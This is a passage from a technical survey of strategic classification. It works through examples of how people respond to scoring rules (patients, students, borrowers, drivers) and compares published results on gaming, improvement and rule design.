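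Efthymiou and colleagues plot β against σ and against δ for their four single-condition beliefs. In all four cases, β falls as σ rises, because the habits become riskier, and rises as the patient accepts a larger δ. At δ = 0.5, σ does not affect β. Some curves stop where no plan can meet the patient's target. As before, the size of her shortfall does not affect β.

The two sets of plots show the same relationship. In these experiments, σ and δ affect the patient's choice only through the product *k*σ, so wanting a 97.5% chance instead of 95% has the same effect on her plan as being 19% less sure of the weights.

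### Not knowing what works

A patient may know the heart-disease score and still be unsure how much a better diet would help. Only the effects of habits are uncertain in this way, because one unit of direct treatment raises a condition by one unit by definition.

Suppose the score uses only diabetes and the patient is unsure about each arrow, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a 95% chance, she needs 1.96 units of diet but still only one unit of treatment. Under the equal-weights score, diet affects the total through four arrows with independent errors, so the standard deviation of its effect is only 0.1 and she needs 1.47 units. Dividing her effort about equally between diet and exercise lowers this to 1.40 units in total.

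She spreads her effort here even though costs are linear. Efthymiou and colleagues use two identical features with independent errors to prove that this can happen whenever there is uncertainty. An investor splits money between two equally promising shares for the same reason, because it reduces the risk without changing the expected return.

In this version, uncertainty about each habit is separate from uncertainty about the others. With quadratic costs, each effort is proportional to its expected contribution divided by the sum of a constant and a multiple of that contribution's variance. Uncertainty would leave the mix of efforts unchanged if every contribution had the same variance, but the variances differ here because only the habits are uncertain.

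When the patient is unsure about both the weights and the effects, her gain depends on products of uncertain numbers. These products do not follow a normal distribution, and the safety-margin condition no longer applies. Efthymiou and colleagues conclude that choosing the best plan is then a non-convex problem, which can be hard to solve.

The proof uses one feature whose weight and effect both have a mean of zero. No amount of effort on that feature gives a patient a better than even chance of passing. The set of acceptable efforts is non-convex only if she would settle for a lower chance, because either a large increase or a large decrease would then be enough. For a target chance above one half, the acceptable efforts on a single feature always form one unbroken range, so a counterexample would need at least two features. The conclusion may well be right for patients who want to be fairly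 sure of passing, but this example does not prove it.

### Should the clinician keep the score secret?

An evaluator who worries about gaming has a reason to hide the rule, because applicants who do not know which proxy counts cannot be sure that inflating a given proxy will help. In the safety-margin model, a larger σ makes every plan require more effort, and once σ is large enough, no plan is worth trying.

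Uncertainty also makes honest effort less worthwhile. Efthymiou and colleagues point out that uncertainty about undesirable features helps β, while uncertainty about desirable ones hurts it. A clinician would therefore like patients to know how much diet affects their score but not how much tablets do. However, patients who do not know how much blood sugar counts also do not know how much a better diet will improve their score.

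A clinician has some choice about what to disclose. Explaining how much habits affect health removes uncertainty that affects only habits, and it doesn't help anyone game the score. The clinician could also publish the list of conditions and say that their weights are non-negative and add up to 1, without saying how the total is divided. Each unit of effort on diet contributes at least 0.84 points under any such division, so 1.19 units are always enough to make up one point.

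Suppose a patient expects diabetes to have a weight of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If she relied on her best guess, she would treat the diabetes, which takes 1.11 units of effort. For a 95% chance of success, she would need about 1.36 units, so she is better off changing her diet. This partial secrecy shifts effort towards habits because she knows what the whole score is worth and is unsure only about which conditions matter most. When all four weights vary independently, the opposite happens.

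Secrecy can also defeat its own purpose by making the classifier less accurate. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an evaluator who classifies people one at a time and revises the rule after mistakes. People cannot see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones, as university applicants may know last year's cutoff. They respond to a weighted average of these earlier rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, with γ between 0 and 1.

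Hiding the current rule can multiply the evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes by a factor of order 1/(1 − γ). In one example, an applicant can stay put, move left or move right. The evaluator has been accepting people on the left, but learns that this applicant should be accepted on the right and changes the rule. If the new rule is public, the applicant moves right and the evaluator makes no more mistakes. If it is hidden, the evaluator wrongly rejects a series of similar applicants, who keep moving left until the old rule has faded from the average. This takes on the order of ten rounds when γ = 0.9.

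A second factor is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same set of features. When a public rule offers an applicant no way to get accepted, the usual models assume she stays where she is, so the evaluator sees her true features. An applicant who is guessing the rule may move anyway, and then the evaluator cannot tell where she started. Shao and colleagues show that each factor is unavoidable in some settings.

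These results describe the worst case and assume that evaluators choose their rules without randomness. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people responded to it. This favours disclosure, because people have to know a rule to respond to it. Most of the damage comes from changing a rule that people cannot see, so a clinician who kept the same secret score for years would suffer less of it. Applicants in the model never become better qualified, so the results concern mistakes, not effort on unobserved causes. They still weaken the case for giving up some honest effort to gain accuracy.

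### Groups that know different things

People who cannot see a rule often ask others how they did. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models groups whose members see the features and scores of earlier applicants from their own group and fit a linear rule to them. If several rules fit equally well, members choose the one with the smallest weights, since they do not want to put effort into features that may not count.

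A group learns about the scoring rule from differences among its members. If nobody in a family has had high blood pressure, the family can't learn the weight on blood pressure by comparing scores, and treats it as zero. If two features always rise and fall together, the family splits their combined weight equally between them. The group's estimate is the projection of the true rule onto the directions in which its members vary.

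This confusion can sometimes help. Suppose the score depends only on diabetes, but diet and blood sugar vary together among a patient's friends. The friends can see what each other eats, though the clinician cannot, and they conclude that diet and diabetes each have a weight of 0.5. A patient who believes them and knows the causal graph thinks diet contributes 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.92 and treatment only 0.5. She changes her diet because she wrongly thinks the clinician can see it.

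It can also do harm. Bechavod and colleagues prove that one group's true quality can fall even when the evaluator chooses the rule that maximizes total improvement across groups. In an invented example of this, a university scores mathematics and languages, which matter equally for true quality, and the effort needed to improve in a subject grows with the square of the improvement. Students in group A know the rule and find languages three times as easy to improve as mathematics. Students in group B find languages twice as hard to improve as mathematics. Anyone in group B who is better than average at one subject is equally far below average in the other, so these students can learn from their group's scores only which subject counts for more.

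The rule that maximizes total improvement weights mathematics and languages in the ratio 1.25 to 2.75, because group A responds strongly to a reward for languages. Group B infers weights of −0.75 on mathematics and 0.75 on languages from the difference between the two. Its students let their mathematics decline by 0.75 and improve their languages by only 0.375, so their true quality falls by 0.375. If the university had published the same weights, these students would have improved by 1.25 in mathematics and 1.375 in languages.

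Bechavod and colleagues also find conditions under which every group improves, such as when the groups have similar costs or when what they know hardly overlaps. In the heart-disease example, group A knows everything that group B knows, and the two groups' costs are very different.

The later paper on fairness by Efthymiou and colleagues combines this model of learning from peers with the causal graph. Members of each group estimate the weights, use the graph to calculate total contributions, and choose their efforts according to their costs. Two groups can differ in desirable effort because one finds it harder or understands the rule less well. The evaluator's limit on the gap applies to both causes together.

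In the experiments with ADULT, a dataset drawn from US census records, the desirable features are education, occupation and type of employer. Efthymiou and colleagues represent each group's knowledge by the five directions in which its members' eight features vary most. Under the strictest limit, accuracy is lowest for the split by education, where it also recovers most slowly as the limit loosens. If one group's costs are twice the other's, accuracy also falls a lot for the splits by age and country under the strictest limits, but it recovers much sooner. When costs are equal, the two groups' total true quality quickly approaches its unconstrained level for every split.

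"Accuracy" here means how close the evaluator's weights are to those of a model fitted to the data, not the share of people classified correctly. The paper takes the arrows from earlier work but draws their sizes at random. The equal-cost version treats a unit of effort on age or sex as being as hard as a unit on education, which makes the results for total quality hard to interpret. The finding about education is more believable because the limit affects exactly the features that separate the two groups.

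Efthymiou and colleagues then run a similar experiment on credit-card clients in Taiwan, with repayment history, bill payment and education as the desirable features. They split the clients by age, education and marital status, and in all three cases the evaluator soon recovers full accuracy as the limit loosens. Their theoretical bounds on the loss of accuracy follow the actual losses fairly closely when the bounds account for the shape of the set of permitted rules. The more general bounds on the loss of total quality barely change with the limit and are far too pessimistic.

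They suggest that accuracy recovers quickly for the age split because younger and older clients know much the same things, with an overlap of 0.93 (1 means identical knowledge). The overlap is about 0.80 for the other two splits, which is the lowest the set-up allows. Each group knows five directions out of six, so any two groups must share at least four. The Taiwan experiment therefore tests only mild differences in knowledge. In the ADULT experiment, each group knows five directions out of eight, so the overlap could be as low as 0.40.

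## A course grade based on a test and homework

Unlike the patients in the heart-disease example, who could not game their score, a student can cheat to get a good grade. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, a teacher combines a test score and a homework score into a course grade. The student divides a fixed amount of effort among studying, cheating on the test and looking up homework answers online. Studying raises both scores, but each kind of cheating raises only one.

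Suppose the student has ten hours. Each hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, each hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, and each hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework. If only the test counted, the student would spend all ten hours cheating on it, and if only the homework counted, she would spend them copying. The teacher can get her to spend all ten hours studying by counting both scores, even though studying is not the best way to raise either one.

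The table shows what one hour adds to the grade when the two weights sum to 1. In the last two columns, cheating is easier and adds 5 points instead of 3.

| Weight on the test | Studying | Cheating on the test (3) | Copying homework (3) | Cheating on the test (5) | Copying homework (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

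An hour of studying raises the grade by 2 points whatever the weights are. When an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one score, it beats studying only if that score has more than 2/3 of the weight. Studying is therefore the best choice as long as each weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. With equal weights, ten hours of studying give a grade of 20, while ten hours of cheating give 15, however the student divides them between the test and the homework.

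When cheating adds 5 points, it beats studying on any score with more than 2/5 of the weight. Either the test or the homework must have at least half the weight, so the student always cheats on at least one of them.

Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that a review site could use the same idea to rank restaurants. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both reviews and customers. A site that counts both therefore gives the restaurant more reason to improve the food.

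### From features to activities

Kleinberg and Raghavan represent the classroom with an effort graph, in which arrows run from activities to observed features. The number on each arrow is the amount that a unit of effort on the activity adds to the feature. In the causal graphs of the earlier sections, arrows run between features, and an agent can also work directly on an observed feature, as the patient does when she takes a tablet for diabetes. In an effort graph, the student cannot work directly on the test score. The teacher sees none of the student's activities, including cheating, so every activity has a direct weight of zero. The student picks the activity with the largest total contribution.

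The heart-disease graph is easy to redraw in this form, with eight activities on the left (changing each of the four habits and treating each of the four conditions) and the four conditions on the right.

### Replacing one activity with another

Whether any weights can get the student to study depends on how quickly she can earn the same scores without studying. If an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 5 points, she can match an hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each, and use the 0.2 hours she saves to raise her scores further. If it adds 3 points, she needs 2/3 of an hour of each, which is longer than studying. At 4 points, both options take an hour, so only equal weights work and the student is indifferent.

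Kleinberg and Raghavan define the substitutability of an activity as the least effort that can replace one unit of it without lowering any score. Let *a*(*k*, *i*) be the number of points that an hour of activity *k* adds to score *i*, and let *y*ₖ be the hours of activity *k* in the replacement. The substitutability of activity *j* is the smallest possible value of

*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₘ

such that *y*₁*a*(1, *i*) + … + *y*ₘ*a*(*m*, *i*) ≥ *a*(*j*, *i*) for every score *i*, with no *y* below zero. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The answer is never above 1, because an hour of any activity can replace itself. Studying has a substitutability of 1 in the first version of the classroom and 0.8 in the second.

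A teacher can also use this condition to work out how much supervision is needed. Suppose both kinds of cheating add 5 points an hour, and a stricter invigilator cuts this to 3 for the test. Replacing an hour of studying then takes 2/3 + 2/5 hours of cheating, or about 1.07. Studying becomes the best choice if the test has between 60% and 67% of the weight, even though copying homework is no harder than before.

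In the heart-disease example, checking substitutability reveals a problem that β, the desirability share, may not reveal. Instead of putting one unit of effort into quitting smoking, a patient could put 0.62 units into her diet and 0.34 into treating her blood pressure. This would take 0.96 units in total and leave all four conditions at least as good as quitting would. If effort costs are linear and equal, no sensible score based on those conditions can give her a reason to quit. If they are convex, she would still put some effort into quitting.

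### Why a weighted average is enough

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem applies to monotone rules, under which raising scores never lowers the grade and raising at least one of them always increases it. If any monotone rule can make a particular effort profile (the hours spent on each activity) a best response, then a linear rule can too. A teacher who wants one student to study therefore gains nothing from a more complicated rule, such as a bonus for doing well on both the test and the homework. Whether the teacher can induce a profile also depends only on which activities it includes. If she can induce one profile that uses every activity in a set, she can induce any division of time among them.

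Half of the proof is the replacement argument. If an activity has a substitutability below 1, a student who spends time on it can switch to its replacement, keep all her scores and have time left over. Under a monotone rule, she can use that time to get a better grade, so her original plan was not a best response.

The other half is to find weights that work whenever the substitutability is 1. It relies on duality, which pairs each linear minimization problem with a maximization problem that has the same answer. Here the maximization problem is to choose non-negative weights that make an hour of studying worth as many grade points as possible, while no activity earns more than 1 point per hour. If the answer is 1, some weights give studying 1 point and every other activity at most 1. With cheating returns of 3, a weight of 1/4 on each score gives studying 1 point and cheating 0.75. With returns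 of 5, neither weight can exceed 1/5, so studying earns at most 0.8, which equals its substitutability.

For a profile with several activities, the replacement argument has to cover every mixture of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan use a similar linear program to find the mixture that is easiest to replace.

The theorem also allows for diminishing returns, such as when it is harder for a student to go from 90% to 95% than from 50% to 55%. Diminishing returns change the weights the teacher needs but not which activities the teacher can encourage. Suppose cheating adds 3 points at first, but after the student has studied for ten hours, homework marks are half as easy to raise as before, while test marks are as easy to raise as ever. The test's weight must then be between 1/5 and 1/2, so that homework counts for enough to make up for the slower progress.

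"Best response" is a weak requirement here because a best response can tie with others. If returns are linear and the teacher wants the student to divide her time between studying and class discussion, an hour of each must raise her grade by the same amount. The student then has no reason to prefer the teacher's intended split over any other.

The theorem also does not cover pass/fail grades, because a student who is safely above the pass mark gains nothing from another point. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules are best when the outcome is accept or reject. The replacement argument still applies if students prefer to work less, since a student who can get the same scores with less work will do so wherever the pass mark is. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the teacher knows the effort graph, which most evaluators would have to learn.

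### Encouraging several activities at once

Suppose a history teacher grades an essay and a presentation. An hour of reading adds 3 points to the essay, an hour of rehearsing adds 3 points to the presentation, and an hour of adapting a project from the internet adds 2 points to both. The student reads if only the essay counts and rehearses if only the presentation counts. But the teacher can't get her to do some of each, because half an hour of reading and half an hour of rehearsing together add 1.5 points to each score, and she can get the same result by adapting a project for 45 minutes.

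Kleinberg and Raghavan use this pattern to show that choosing the best profile can be very hard. They build courses with many good activities and a shortcut for every pair that the teacher cannot encourage together. Finding the largest set of good activities that can go together is then as hard as finding the largest group of party guests in which no two know each other, a standard NP-hard problem. Their proof gives the replacement effort for such a pair as 2/3, which does not quite match the scores, but the proof works with the correct figure of 3/4.

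The difficulty disappears if the teacher can encourage all the good activities together, or if there are few enough of them for a computer to check every combination. In those cases, a fast method can find the best profile for any concave objective, which includes most preferences for a balanced mix.

Choosing the weights raises the convexity problem from the heart-disease section. In the history course, grading only the essay and grading only the presentation both keep the student away from the borrowed project, but the average of the two rules leads her to choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that only rules with a single nonzero weight work in this example. With their numbers and linear returns, a rule works if it gives one piece of work at least twice the weight of the other, but the suitable rules still do not form a convex set. The suitable rules do form a convex set if the teacher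 wants to encourage just one activity.

### What older theories would predict

Writers on management and economics warned about rewarding proxies long before computer scientists did. Kerr (1995) collects examples from business, medicine, war and universities in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article. Society hopes that students will learn, but employers and graduate schools reward grades, so Kerr considers it rational for students to buy term papers and plagiarize. He advises managers to find out what behavior their rewards encourage and then reward the behavior they want.

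A teacher who cannot see studying cannot follow this advice directly. But in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom, she can get B by rewarding A if B is a good enough way of achieving A. One of Kerr's examples shows how this can fail. A health insurer judged its claims staff by customers' complaints and returned checks, and by how many claims they paid within two days. Customers complained about underpayments but often kept quiet about overpayments, and asking doctors for clarification took time. New employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. Like the teacher, the insurer had two measures, but paying when in doubt improved both.

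Goodhart's law began as an observation about monetary policy. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), early research by the economist Charles Goodhart suggested a fairly stable relationship between money and movements in output and prices. He later concluded that such regularities collapse when a government relies on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that people have since interpreted the law much more widely. Kleinberg and Raghavan take it to mean that a proxy stops being a useful measure once it becomes a goal.

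The law implies that grades stop reflecting learning once students care about them. If each hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, this happens when the test has three quarters of the weight. Students then spend ten hours cheating and score 30 on the test without learning anything, whereas ten hours of studying would have earned them 20. If the test and homework have equal weight, everyone studies, and students with more time learn more and get higher grades. Grades still reflect learning in this case because studying, which produced good grades in the first place, is the easiest way to raise them.

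Economists have a more precise theory of what happens when a measured task competes with an unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, which teachers spend some effort on even without a bonus. If the tests are perfectly accurate, the best reward for an extra unit of effort on basic skills is

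*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ comes from the teacher's costs and equals the effort she takes away from thinking skills for each unit she adds to basic skills. When both values are 1, the best reward is 0.5 if she takes away half a unit and zero if she takes away a full unit. It is 1.5 if teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that she adds half a unit of effort to them. Inaccurate tests reduce the best reward further when the teacher dislikes risk.

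Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even for someone who does not mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can easily measure whether a remodeling contractor finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous and pays attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all his attention to it, and in the model a job done without any care is worthless.

An activity that raises neither score, such as following up a question out of curiosity, has a substitutability of zero in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, and no monotone grade can encourage it. Holmstrom and Milgrom would make the grade matter less, so that students have less reason to drop what they already do for its own sake. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student does nothing for its own sake. She has a fixed amount of effort and puts all of it into the grade, however little the grade counts. Her choices therefore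 depend only on the balance between the test and homework weights, and halving both changes nothing. Fixed effort is a reasonable assumption for the evening before a deadline but less so for a whole school career. Field trials that paid for school results give some evidence of how students respond to stronger rewards.

The teacher in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom can also give high marks without spending anything. In *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms*, Alon, Dobson and colleagues (2020) contrast such evaluators with employers, who have to pay for good performance.

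### One grading rule for different students

All the students in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom have the same effort graph. Alon and colleagues consider students who differ but, for fairness, must be graded by the same rule. In their example, an hour of studying adds 4 points to the first student's test score and *p* points to her homework, while an hour of cheating adds 9 points to her homework. For the second student, the test and the homework are swapped. A teacher could easily get either student to study by grading only the work that student cannot cheat on.

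With *p* = 6, equal weights get both students to study, since an hour of studying adds 5 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 4.5. With *p* = 4, no weights get both to study, because the first student studies only if the test has at least 5/9 of the weight, and the second only if the homework does. But the teacher can instead count only the lower of the two scores. This works because studying raises both scores equally, while time spent cheating would leave one of them lower.

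With *p* = 1, no monotone rule works. If the first student studies for an hour, she gets 4 on the test and 1 on the homework. If she spends half the hour cheating, she gets 2 and 5. To keep her from cheating, the rule must rank 4 and 1 at least as high as 2 and 5. It must also rank 2 and 5 above 1 and 4, because both scores are higher, so 4 and 1 must rank above 1 and 4. The second student's choice requires the opposite. The same inequalities show that, in this example, weights work when *p* is at least 5, counting the lower score works when *p* is at least 4, and no monotone rule works when *p* is below 4.

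Alon and colleagues turn this argument into a general test. They draw an arrow from one student to another if the first can match the second's honest scores by cheating at least part of the time. The rule must then give the first student's honest scores at least as good a grade as the second's, and a strictly better one if the first student can beat the second's scores outright. A monotone rule can keep everyone honest unless these requirements form a cycle in which at least one is strict.

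When no rule can get every student to study, finding a monotone rule that gets as many as possible to do so is also NP-hard, even with only two scores. A fast method can find the best linear rule for any fixed number of scores, but that rule may get far fewer students to study than a more complicated rule would. Alon and colleagues construct classes of any size in which a linear rule gets only one student to study, while a nonlinear rule gets them all to.

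### Grades over several rounds

*Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends the classroom example to several rounds and gives the student a new budget of effort in each. She wants the highest total grade, and what she learns carries over between rounds. If she studies this week, she may still know the material next week, but if she copies the homework, she has to copy again.

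In the example, each kind of cheating adds 3 points to one score, and studying adds 1 point to each score. With only one round, the teacher cannot choose weights that make the student study, because 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1. Over three rounds with equal weights, a unit of studying in the first round earns 1 point in every round, or 3 in total, and a unit in the second round earns 2. A unit of cheating earns 1.5 points in total, whichever round the student does it in. She therefore studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the third. The last round is the same as the one-round problem, so no choice of weights can stop her cheating then.

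Linear rules are still as powerful as monotone ones here, although the teacher may want different weights in different rounds. Harris and colleagues also give a formula for how many rounds are enough. A single rule has to deter both kinds of cheating at once, but the formula as printed allows a different choice of score for deterring each kind, and for this classroom it wrongly implies that the student will study even in the last round. The student studies as long as at least two more rounds remain if the teacher grades on one score throughout, or at least one more if the teacher weights the two scores equally.

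They also claim that when returns are linear, the teacher can encourage the average of any two plans she can encourage separately. Their method for finding the best grading policy depends on this claim. The history course is a counterexample even with one round, because the teacher can get the student to read or to rehearse but not to do half of each. The method therefore has no general guarantee, although the result about linear rules does not depend on it.

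In this model, the knowledge the student keeps after the first round never fades. Even if she keeps only a tenth of what she learned, she will study whenever at least five more rounds remain. If she instead forgot the same fraction of her knowledge every round, the value of studying would be limited however long the course lasted. If she kept less than a third each round, a unit of studying would always earn less than the 1.5 points from cheating.

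### Promotion when gaming is always cheaper

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) includes forgetting in its model. The evaluator sees only one score, and raising it by gaming always takes less effort than raising it by improving a skill, so in a single round nobody would improve. Huang and colleagues therefore use a series of levels, each with a higher threshold and a larger reward than the one below. People with a high enough score move up a level, people with a low score move down, and everyone in between stays where they are.

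Improving now reduces the work people have to do later. Let *g* be the fraction of a skill that remains after one round, and let *d* be the value people place on a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. If improving costs *c*⁺ per unit, its effective long-term cost is (1 − *dg*)*c*⁺. If that is more than the cost of gaming, no ladder can get anyone to improve. With *d* and *g* both at 0.8, this happens when improving costs more than about 2.8 times as much as gaming.

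Even below that limit, forgetting sets a ceiling on the skill a ladder can sustain, because people with more skill lose more of it each round. Huang and colleagues remove the ceiling by assuming that promotion itself raises people's skill, perhaps by giving them access to better teaching. Each level adds a fixed boost *b*, so a person who stays at level *l* without making any effort ends up with skill *b*(*l* − 1)/(1 − *g*), where the boost exactly replaces what they forget. They show that thresholds set at these points can raise people's skill to any height through honest effort alone, as long as the rewards are large enough and gaming does not take too little effort. With the same values of *d* and *g*, improving can take up to about 2.1 times as much effort as gaming.

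The spacing matters because promotion helps people who cheated as much as anyone else. If the thresholds are too low, people can game their way to a promotion and let the boost bring their skill up to the required standard. If the thresholds are too high, people have to keep working to stay where they are. In one simulation where gaming was too easy for the guarantee to hold, the agent gamed its way to the top level, dropped down and gamed its way back up several times. It made one honest effort, and only after the boosts had raised its skill enough to make that worthwhile.

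Huang and colleagues also simulate borrowers who move from basic credit products to larger loans. The starting scores come from FICO credit data, but the costs, the rate of forgetting and the boost are assumptions, so the results are weak evidence of how real borrowers behave. They are more useful for showing what happens when an evaluator designs the ladder around wrong assumptions. An evaluator that overestimated by 10% how much skill people retain lost 82% of its utility, and everyone ended up gaming. Underestimating retention by 30% reduced its utility by only 0.2%. Overestimating people's patience by 10% led to a 33% loss, while underestimating it by 30% led to almost none. An evaluator who is unsure should therefore assume that people forget quickly and care little about the future.

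## A car insurer that cannot see how carefully people drive

Car insurers often charge less to people who have taken a driving course. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) point out in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that a reckless driver who takes the course for the discount may only be gaming the score, or may learn to drive more safely, which saves the insurer money.

The teacher in the last section knew how each activity would affect her students' scores and cared only about which activities they chose. The insurer cares about an outcome, the cost of accidents, and does not know what drivers will do to get a lower price. This cost also depends on how carefully they drive, which the insurer cannot see and so cannot include in the score.

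### Actions with side effects

One action can change several features. Buying a new car might add 2 to the car's safety rating and 10,000 to the cost of replacing it after a crash. Shavit and colleagues record these effects in a matrix *M*, which has a row for every feature, visible or hidden, and a column for every action. Each column lists the effects of one unit of that action. If *a* lists how much of each action a driver takes, her features change by *Ma*.

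Let ω be the list of weights in the insurer's rule, and let ω⋆ be the list of the features' true effects on the outcome. The outcome is the saving on accidents, so higher is better. The matrix *V* keeps the visible features and replaces the hidden ones with zero.

A driver wants the highest score after subtracting the cost of her effort, which is half the sum of the squared amounts. If one unit of an action raises her score by *s*, then *a* units leave her with *sa* − *a*²/2, which is largest when *a* = *s*. She does two units of an action that earns 2 points per unit, and half a unit of one that earns half a point. The points per unit are *M*ᵀ*V*ω, so this is also the list of actions she takes, and her features change by

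*MM*ᵀ*V*ω.

The improvement in the outcome is the sum of each feature's change times its true effect. It also equals the sum of the insurer's weights on the visible features, each multiplied by a number the insurer cannot change. For each feature, that number is the sum, over all actions, of how much the action raises the feature times how much it improves the outcome. These numbers form the vector *VMM*ᵀω⋆.

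Larger weights make drivers do more of everything, so Shavit and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the squared weights to add up to at most 1. Under this limit, a weighted sum is largest when the weights are proportional to the numbers they multiply. The rule that improves outcomes most is therefore

ω = *VMM*ᵀω⋆ / ‖*VMM*ᵀω⋆‖,

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length, and it improves the outcome by ‖*VMM*ᵀω⋆‖. A feature earns its weight from everything that people do to change it, including the side effects.

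### Why reward car ownership?

The insurer in the paper's example sees whether customers own a car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle licence. Customers can buy a car or learn to ride a motorcycle. People who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride makes people better at predicting what motorcyclists will do on the road, but also more reckless.

| Feature | Can the insurer see it? | True effect on the outcome | Change from buying a car | Change from learning to ride |
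|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a car | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driving a minivan | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorcycle licence | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful driving | No | 1 | 2 | −2 |

A unit of car buying improves the outcome by 2, all of it through careful driving. A unit of learning to ride changes the outcome by 1 − 2 = −1. Ownership therefore gets a weight proportional to 1 × 2 = 2 and the licence gets −1. The minivan gets 0 because neither action affects it. Dividing by the length of (2, 0, −1) gives the best rule, (2, 0, −1)/√5, or about (0.89, 0, −0.45).

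In response, drivers do 0.89 units of car buying and −0.45 units of learning to ride. Careful driving rises by 2 × 0.89 + 2 × 0.45 = 2.68, and the loss of licences subtracts 0.45 from the outcome, which therefore improves by √5, or about 2.24. The insurer gives the largest reward to car ownership, which has no effect of its own on accidents, and penalises the only visible feature that directly reduces them.

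*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) builds on an argument for relying on causal features, which is that their relationship to the outcome stays the same when people respond. The licence is the only visible causal feature here. If the insurer rewards it alone, with the rule (0, 0, 1), drivers put one unit of effort into learning to ride and the outcome gets worse by 1. The licence still helps as much as before, but the drivers who get one become more reckless.

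The patients in the heart-disease example worked on their habits because the habits improved something the clinician measured, but careful driving improves nothing this insurer measures. A customer who only drove more carefully would therefore pay the same price. She becomes more careful only as a side effect of what she does to get the discount.

The model allows negative amounts of an action, but a negative amount of learning to ride is hard to interpret. A driver can let her licence lapse, but this may not make her less reckless, and most customers have no licence to give up. If negative amounts are impossible, the penalty achieves nothing. Rewarding ownership alone then improves the outcome by 2, while the rule (2, 0, −1)/√5 improves it by only 1.79 because it puts part of its limited weight on the penalty.

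The example also depends on the size of the side effects. If learning to ride reduced people's careful driving by less than one unit, the insurer should reward people for having the licence. All the numbers are invented, and the paper has no data on drivers.

Measuring something that careful driving affects would help more than adjusting the weights. Suppose the insurer installs a device that scores how smoothly people brake, and each unit of careful driving adds half a point to that score. Customers can now also earn a discount by deciding to drive more carefully, which improves the outcome by 1 per unit. The weights on ownership, the licence and braking should then be in the ratio 2 to −1 to 3.5. This improves the outcome by 4.15 instead of 2.24, while rewarding smooth braking alone would improve it by 3.5.

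### Accuracy, outcomes and causes

Besides safer driving, an insurer wants prices that match each customer's expected costs, since a price that is too low loses money and a competitor can undercut one that is too high. It may also want to know the true effects of the features, perhaps to design a road-safety campaign. Shavit and colleagues use their example to argue that these three goals can require three different rules.

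They do so in words, but we can calculate the rules with a few more assumptions. Suppose that before anyone responds, every feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Minivans and careful driving have a correlation of 0.5, because minivan drivers are often worried parents, and no other features are correlated. Half of the customers respond to the rule and the rest never look at it. For each rule, the insurer sets the base price that makes its predictions most accurate.

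| Rule | Weight on car | Weight on minivan | Weight on licence | Change in outcome for those who respond | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects of visible features | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |
| Regression on data from before anyone responds | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.75 |
| Most accurate once people respond | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 1.04 |
| Best outcomes | 0.89 | 0 | −0.45 | 2.24 | 4.28 |

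The regression rewards owning a minivan because it is a sign of a careful driver. Nobody in the example can buy a minivan for the discount, so it remains a good sign, but rewarding it does not make anyone safer. The most accurate rule gives less weight to the licence than the regression does, because some reckless drivers now get one for the discount, but the outcome gets slightly worse under this rule.

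The rule with the best outcomes is also the least accurate. It charges too little to people who owned a car all along, since they are no safer than before. If every customer responded the same way, the insurer could correct for this by changing the base price. The insurer cannot do that here because half of them do not respond, and it cannot tell which half.

Finding the most accurate rule is harder than finding the one with the best outcomes. The weights affect both the prediction and the behaviour the insurer is trying to predict, which generally makes the problem non-convex. Shavit and colleagues have a method that is guaranteed to work if the original regression overestimates how much people's responses improve the outcome, but not if it underestimates the improvement. The guarantee covers the regression in the table, which predicts an improvement of 1 when the outcome actually gets worse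 by 1.

If the insurer could see every feature, including careful driving, the true effects would give the most accurate predictions but not the best outcomes. Shavit and colleagues say they would give both, which contradicts their own formula. Among rules of length 1, the best is proportional to (2, 0, −1, 6) and improves the outcome by 6.4, while the one proportional to the true effects, (0, 0, 1, 1), improves it by only 3.5. The best rule does better because it also takes into account how easily people can change each feature.

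### Hidden features that nothing affects

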